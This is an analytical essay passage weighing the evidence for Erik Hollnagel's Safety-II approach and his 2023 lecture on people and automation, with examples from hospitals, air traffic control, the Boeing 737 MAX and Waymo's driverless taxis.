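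Hollnagel had just completed a pilot study in Sweden in which staff met briefly every day and followed a structured method for holding and recording their conversations. Wachter pointed out that a hospital with patients waiting in its emergency room might struggle to find the time. Hollnagel replied that the benefit would come, but nobody could measure it in the next two weeks or two months. He said staff would understand their colleagues better and become more efficient, and he was "sure patients also become healthier because of that".

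The host of the podcast Safety on Tap wrote that Hollnagel was on the show because his ideas make sense, not because the host was "a believer". His ideas do make sense, but that doesn't show that they make patients healthier.

### What happened when hospitals tried it

*Experience of learning from everyday work in daily safety huddles* (Wahl, Stenmarker and Ros, 2022) is a later study of what was probably the same Swedish project. It describes a 16-bed neonatal unit in Jönköping that began holding afternoon meetings in October 2018. The unit developed them in close cooperation with Hollnagel, who attended one of the early meetings. Staff discussed questions such as "How have we succeeded today?" and what they had done to make sure that every child was fed. The meetings were meant to last 5 to 10 minutes, and 8 to 10 people usually came, so each one took 40 to 100 minutes of staff time in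 total.

The researchers surveyed the staff four times up to December 2020 and found almost no change in their ratings of safety culture. The only significant change was that staff gave a lower rating to the statement that they spoke up when something was about to go wrong. This is weak evidence against the meetings, because only 44–59% of staff answered each survey and the median answers to ten of the eleven statements were already 4 or 5 out of 5 at the start. The unit's management and the format of the meetings also changed during the study, which continued into the pandemic. The researchers did not measure patients' health.

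Their 14 interviews are more informative. Staff generally liked having time to reflect, but they found it hard to learn from things that had gone well. One nurse recalled discussing how colleagues had covered for each other's coffee breaks, which was good but offered "no real learning opportunities". The clearest benefit to a patient came from talking about a mistake. Staff had discussed an error with a drug that came in two dilutions, and when it nearly happened again, a nurse noticed before anyone gave the drug. In the 2020 survey, somebody complained that no one dared to say anything negative. A meeting that discouraged people from reporting mistakes would have lost conversations like the one about the drug error.

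Staff elsewhere have also returned to familiar habits. In *FRAM analysis of successful hospital discharge* (2026), health-care professionals used Hollnagel's FRAM method to study discharges that went well. The model helped them understand one another's work, but they then tried mainly to close the gap between work-as-imagined and work-as-done and to limit variability. The study recommends having a moderator keep these discussions to Safety-II principles. Perhaps the staff needed better guidance, but they may also have found gaps that needed closing.

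Verhagen and colleagues think the method itself is partly responsible. They are sympathetic to Safety-II, and one of them, de Vos, suggested the marriage analogy. They point out that FRAM describes how work varies but offers little guidance on what to change. Its handbook refers to "dampening" variability that is getting out of control, but they can't see how to do that without the constraints that Safety-II criticises. They also find too little guidance on how to combine Safety-II with existing methods, and few studies that develop and test an intervention.

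### The case against Safety-II and the replies

Cooper (2020), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, is much harsher. He groups Safety-II with several related approaches as the "New View", a label that Hollnagel's essay refuses to apply to resilience engineering. Cooper calls their main ideas untested propositions and writes that no peer-reviewed evidence shows whether any of them is valid, let alone whether they reduce injuries. He argues that their supporters use traditional methods when they face an actual safety problem. He also complains that Hollnagel keeps changing his definitions and seems content to replace safety with resilience. The essay supports both complaints, although Hollnagel presents the changes as progress.

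More evidence is available now, but little of it concerns harm. For *Strategies and tools to learn from work that goes well within healthcare* (2025), Birkeli, Lindahl and colleagues searched the literature up to February 2023 and found 22 articles about 16 tools, not counting FRAM. Five of the articles reported no empirical study. Most of the others assessed whether a tool gave insight into everyday work or improved morale, and staff generally welcomed the tools.

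Two of the British studies in the review had encouraging results for patients or prescribing. On an acute medical unit, staff met to work out why a particular case had gone well, and the rate of cardiac arrests fell by more than half. In a children's intensive care unit, staff sent positive feedback to colleagues whose antibiotic prescribing met a "gold standard" or who gave new antibiotics on time, and antibiotic use fell by 6.5%. Birkeli and colleagues rate both studies as high quality, but the studies may not test Hollnagel's theory. Both focused on unusually good work, whereas he wants people to study ordinary work. Rewarding staff for meeting a prescribing standard is also close to the compliance he distrusts.

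Verhagen and colleagues see a deeper difficulty in testing Safety-II, because it seems paradoxical to judge it by accident rates when it involves looking beyond them. They suggest using teachers' methods of assessing competence, such as portfolios, to assess abilities such as learning. But the paradox is smaller than it looks, because Hollnagel told the pilots that making things go well reduces accidents, and an accident rate is a fair test of that claim.

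The best result so far was measured this way, by counting failures. In the 2026 Lund anniversary volume edited by Woltjer and Bergström, Bram Couteaux of the airline Transavia and Anthony Smoker of Lund University review seven empirical papers on Safety-II, five of them from conferences. One is Couteaux's own study of landings. Airlines want an aircraft to be "stabilised", with its speed and descent under control, well before it touches down. Couteaux analysed how crews achieved stabilised approaches in a sample of 5,000 flights, rather than studying the minority that went wrong. He tested the findings in a simulator, and the airline changed its procedures and training. A year later, unstabilised approaches had fallen by 37%.

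This is a large improvement in something that matters to safety, and it came from studying successes. The review mentions no comparison group, though, so part of the fall may have come from other changes that year, or from giving crews more training on landings. Couteaux and Smoker think the seven papers make it hard to maintain that Safety-II has no practical merit, but they do not consider it a "fully validated" theory. They think it is valuable because it brings out what practitioners know about doing the work safely, so that an organisation can use it.

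An emergency-department study supports this more modest claim. In *A Safety-II approach to learn from practice variation in the diagnostic process*, researchers observed how staff differed in reaching diagnoses, then identified the best practices and introduced them more widely. Staff adopted the changes readily, and other specialties copied some of them. Adopting changes is an achievement in a busy hospital, but it doesn't show that diagnoses became more accurate.

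In their 2026 assessment of Hollnagel's influence on patient safety, Sujan and colleagues describe his lasting contribution as a new way of looking at safety, and explicitly not as a set of interventions. They don't base their case on trials. They also credit him with building communities, including the Resilient Health Care Society and a network of FRAM users, that help practitioners apply the ideas and guard against superficial versions. Mark Sujan also co-wrote the 2022 critique with Verhagen and de Vos.

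Hollnagel's influence extends beyond health care. Stéphane De Wolf, another contributor to the Lund volume, reports that FRAM now appears for the first time in the safety manual of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation. According to *From HRO to HRE* (2026), an article on patient-safety management, a growing number of health-care organisations are open to newer approaches of this kind, but their action plans still fall short of putting them into effect.

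## The 2023 lecture on people and automation

If work goes well because people keep adjusting it, a machine that takes over part of the work may also remove some of the adjusting. Hollnagel discussed this problem in *Human factors in control*, his lecture to Norwegian specialists at a forum meeting in Ålesund in April. The forum's summary, HFC (2023), also lists talks on autonomous passenger ferries and remotely operated airport towers, so some of his listeners were building or running the kind of system he was criticising.

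### Eleven minutes an hour

Hollnagel takes an example from air traffic control at Langen, near Frankfurt. The standard instruction to an arriving flight is "DLH123, Langen Radar identified, cleared OSMAX 25 Transition, high speed approved", which takes 4.7 seconds to say. The controller actually says "Gude, DLH123, OSMAX 25 Transition, high speed", which takes 3.0 seconds even with the local greeting "Gude".

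Each arrival needs about 14 transmissions, not counting readbacks, in which pilots repeat an instruction to confirm it. At 50 arrivals an hour, that is 700 transmissions. Cutting one second from each frees 700 seconds, or nearly 12 minutes.

His case is stronger than this sum suggests. If all 700 transmissions took 4.7 seconds, controllers would talk for 55 minutes of every hour. On a single frequency, that would leave pilots less than half a second for each readback. At 3.0 seconds, controllers would talk for 35 minutes. Real transmissions vary in length and traffic may be spread over several frequencies, but a busy controller who followed the standard wording every time might not be able to do the job.

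The short version leaves out "identified", which tells the pilot that the controller has found the aircraft on radar, "cleared", which makes the route an authorisation, and "approved", which makes the high speed a permission rather than an order. A crew that lands at Frankfurt every day can infer what is missing, but a crew on its first visit may not. If a misunderstanding takes ten seconds to sort out, the short version saves time overall as long as fewer than one in six transmissions causes one. However, misunderstandings are dangerous when nobody notices them, and the slides don't include an estimate of how often that happens.

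Hollnagel presents the example as an efficiency-thoroughness trade-off, but managers may soon take the choice away from controllers. He quotes a "law of stretched systems", which he credits to Lawrence Hirschhorn, that organisations use every improvement to work faster or harder. SESAR, the European air traffic research programme, aimed to triple capacity, make flying ten times safer, halve costs and cut environmental impact by 10%. Hollnagel asks whether all four are possible at once. If managers fill the 11 minutes with more arrivals, controllers can no longer go back to the standard phrase when they are unsure of a crew.

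### Three ways to divide the work

Engineers have traditionally treated this kind of variability as a weakness and tried to reduce it through training, design and automation. Hollnagel quotes a 1959 warning about training from the researchers Taylor and Garvey. Well-trained operators may do equally well with a good machine and a poor one, so a buyer may choose the poor one, and its faults then reappear when the operators are under stress.

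Engineers who automate a system have to decide which tasks to give to people and which to machines. Under what Hollnagel calls the left-over principle, they automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people. This is efficient, but the remaining tasks may not form a sensible job.

The compensatory principle goes back to the American psychologist Paul Fitts, whose 1951 report on air traffic control compared people with machines. The Fitts list covers abilities such as speed, power, consistency, memory, reasoning and perception, and each task goes to whichever of the two is better at it. The approach is still popular. *The Many Meanings of AI*, Hollnagel's December 2021 opinion piece for EUROCONTROL's magazine, quotes a 2019 strategy from FABEC, a group of European countries that manage their airspace together. Under that strategy, controllers would do the challenging work and the machine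 would do the routine work.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, argue that the comparison rests on the mistaken assumption that an engineer can swap a person for a machine and change nothing else. Such a swap generally works only when the parts don't interact. A controller who handles routine flights also learns from them what the traffic is doing. If a machine takes those flights, the controller may know less when a difficult one arrives.

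Hollnagel prefers the complementarity principle, under which engineers divide the work so that people keep their skills and stay in control. He would deliberately let the abilities of people and machines overlap, so that they can reassign work as the situation changes, an arrangement he calls function congruence. On a ferry, for example, the software might steer across open water and the captain might take over in a crowded harbour. His slides compare four ways to share two tasks, noticing problems and correcting them:

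| Who notices | Who corrects | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | The operator stays involved | Overload, which delays the system |
| Person | Machine | Better correction of disturbances | The operator stops understanding the process |
| Machine | Person | Less monotony | The operator pays less attention |
| Machine | Machine | Works well in the conditions it was designed for | The operator loses understanding and skill |

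Every arrangement has a risk, so it is useful to be able to switch between them. But overlap is expensive, because the ferry company has to pay for both software that can steer and a captain who practises steering. It must also be clear at every moment which of them is in charge.

### Joint cognitive systems

Hollnagel treats people and machines as a joint cognitive system, a single unit that he and David Woods proposed in 1983. He asks whether the unit as a whole can keep control of what it is doing, rather than choosing between people and machines. In aviation, the pilots and the cockpit automation form one such system. It is part of a larger system that includes air traffic control, which is part of a still larger one that includes the airlines and the weather.

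Hollnagel decides where a system ends by asking whether something matters to keeping control and whether the system can control it effectively. If both answers are yes, as with an aircraft's engines, it has to be part of the system. If it matters but the system can't control it, people should look for an indirect way to deal with it, as pilots do when they use a forecast to plan a route around a storm. Something that doesn't matter but can be controlled may be included, and something that neither matters nor can be controlled should be left out.

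Hollnagel and Dekker's discussion of the Boeing 737 MAX shows why the boundary matters. Boeing added software to make the aircraft behave more like earlier 737s, and insisted that pilots switching from those models needed no new training. Pilots didn't know the software existed. In two fatal accidents it pushed the nose down, and the pilots had little chance of working out why. A designer who checked only whether the software gave the right output for its input could have missed this problem, because it concerned what the pilots knew.

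The joint view is better for finding such a problem than for fixing it. The joint system lost control in both accidents, but Boeing still had to decide whether to change the software, the sensors or the training, which meant examining the parts separately again.

### The ironies of automation

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge used "irony" to mean a solution that makes the problem bigger. Hollnagel's slides give two examples. Designers want to remove unreliable operators, but designers' own errors can be a major source of trouble. A designer who tries to eliminate the operator also still leaves that person "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate".

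Hollnagel and Dekker add that companies install a control system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. Checking takes skill, since someone who has never run the process won't know what to look for. The more advanced the system is, the more depends on the operator in the cases it can't handle.

Bainbridge's ironies show that automation can make the remaining work harder, but not that it makes the whole system less safe. Suppose a plant's operators deal with 99,000 ordinary situations and 1,000 difficult ones. They mishandle 1 in 1,000 of the ordinary ones and 1 in 50 of the difficult ones, which makes 119 failures. The company then automates the ordinary situations perfectly. The operators get out of practice and mishandle 1 in 10 of the difficult ones. Their failure rate on the difficult situations is five times higher, but total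 failures have fallen to 100. If they mishandled 1 in 5, there would be 200 failures, and the plant would have been safer without the automation.

### Four objections and a Danish hospital

Hollnagel sets four common assumptions about automation against what he thinks is true:

1. Engineers assume they can describe the abilities of people and machines with one set of characteristics. He replies that these abilities depend on the context.
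2. They assume that people and machines can have clearly defined roles. He replies that moving from automatic to manual operation is complicated, and people may intervene wrongly.
3. They assume they can predict exactly what automation will do. He replies that it changes the nature of the system, and that people often miss its long-term effects on how work is organised.
4. They assume that automation will reduce human error and make the system more reliable. He replies that it doesn't reduce the number of failures, but changes the ways in which the system fails.

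He gave an example of the third in the 2019 PSNet interview. Health-care managers in Denmark bought a very expensive records system, which he didn't name. They expected doctors to dictate their own notes, so they dismissed nearly all the secretaries. The system didn't work as it should and didn't improve efficiency, and about two years later the managers had to hire many secretaries back. Hollnagel blamed developers who promised too much and didn't understand how health care is done in practice.

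The managers had evidently misjudged how much they depended on the secretaries. But the software also didn't work, and a better system might have justified some of the cuts. Hollnagel gave no figures for costs, staff or delays, so it is hard to tell how much of the trouble came from the cuts and how much from the software. Either way, the managers could have kept the secretaries until the system was shown to work.

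### Do machines only react?

Hollnagel ends the lecture by contrasting machines, which he calls reactive, with people, whom he calls "proactive". He thinks automation is good at compensating for disturbances and people are good at anticipating them. In an essay on feedback, Hollnagel (2024) describes a purely mechanical example of control, the governor that James Watt introduced in 1788 to regulate the steam in his engines. The governor reduces the steam only after the engine has started running too fast. By contrast, a driver who sees brake lights three cars ahead can slow down before the gap to the car in front closes.

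The paper with Dekker describes machines more formally, as finite automata. An automaton has a set of inputs *I*, a set of outputs *O* and a set of internal states *S*. The current state and the input determine both the next state, by the rule λ: *S* × *I* → *S*, and the output, by the rule δ: *S* × *I* → *O*. If the rules don't cover an input, the machine does nothing or moves to a default state, and if it misreads an input, it may end up in a state that nobody planned for. The user therefore has to behave like an automaton too, responding only in ways the designer expected, as in a telephone menu.

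This is a good account of why rigid software is frustrating, but it doesn't show that machines can't anticipate. A ship's computer can store another vessel's position and speed, calculate that the two will collide in ten minutes, and turn the ship now, even though every step follows from a state and an input. The 1983 definition of a cognitive system, which Hollnagel and Dekker quote, even includes the ability to plan.

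Air traffic controllers already use software that predicts possible conflicts between aircraft. Alex Bristol, the head of the Swiss air navigation company Skyguide, describes a British example, iFACTS, in his foreword to *People in Control?* (2024), the issue of HindSight magazine that carried Hollnagel's essay. iFACTS also lets controllers test their options, and Bristol says it helped them handle more traffic comfortably and safely. The controllers still made the decisions, so iFACTS fits Hollnagel's advice to support people rather than replace them, but it is a counterexample to his claim that machines only react.

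Software agents go further, because they can plan a long task, carry it out and change the plan when a step fails. So "Machines react" is no longer true of all machines, although an agent that plans well may still fail to foresee something an experienced operator would expect.

In a 2021 opinion piece that discusses AI directly, Hollnagel wrote that machines don't know what they are doing or imagine the outcome, and that people should use digital technology to amplify what they do well while staying in control. Neither of his 2024 pieces discusses present-day AI, so they don't show what he thinks of these agents.

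### Driverless cars as a test

Waymo's driverless taxis are a useful test of the fourth objection, though Hollnagel does not make this comparison. Waymo compared its cars' crashes over more than 270 million driverless miles, up to the end of June 2026, with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance. Its cars had 841 fewer crashes that caused injury, a reduction of 82%, which implies about 185 such crashes instead of more than 1,000. Waymo also reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, a reduction of 95%, which leaves about three.

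Automation can reduce the number of failures, at least when the failures are road injuries, so Hollnagel's claim that it doesn't is wrong as a general rule. The other half of his claim, that automation changes how systems fail, is better supported. According to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, adds that Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven into work zones and that one had tried to pass a police traffic break, in which officers hold back traffic. On 11 November the state's motor vehicle department barred the cars from freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety".

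Roadworks are foreseeable, but they change what a driver can normally expect of a freeway. Human drivers also enter closures by mistake, usually one at a time and for different reasons. Cars that run the same software may all make the same mistake, which puts a road crew at risk, and Waymo's crash figures don't reflect that risk unless somebody is hurt.

The crash figures and the ban also concern partly different driving. Waymo's human benchmarks are for surface streets, according to an earlier version of its safety page, so a low crash rate there doesn't establish that the cars are safer on freeways. Anyone comparing the cars with human drivers at roadworks would need to know how many closures each had passed correctly. Hollnagel complains that accident statistics lack this kind of denominator.

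Hollnagel's test for the boundary of a joint system is more helpful here than his general claim about failures. Road crews and police officers affect whether a driverless car stays in control, but the car can't control them, so by his rule Waymo should look for an indirect way to do so. It could arrange for crews to report a closure to the company before they start closing the road.
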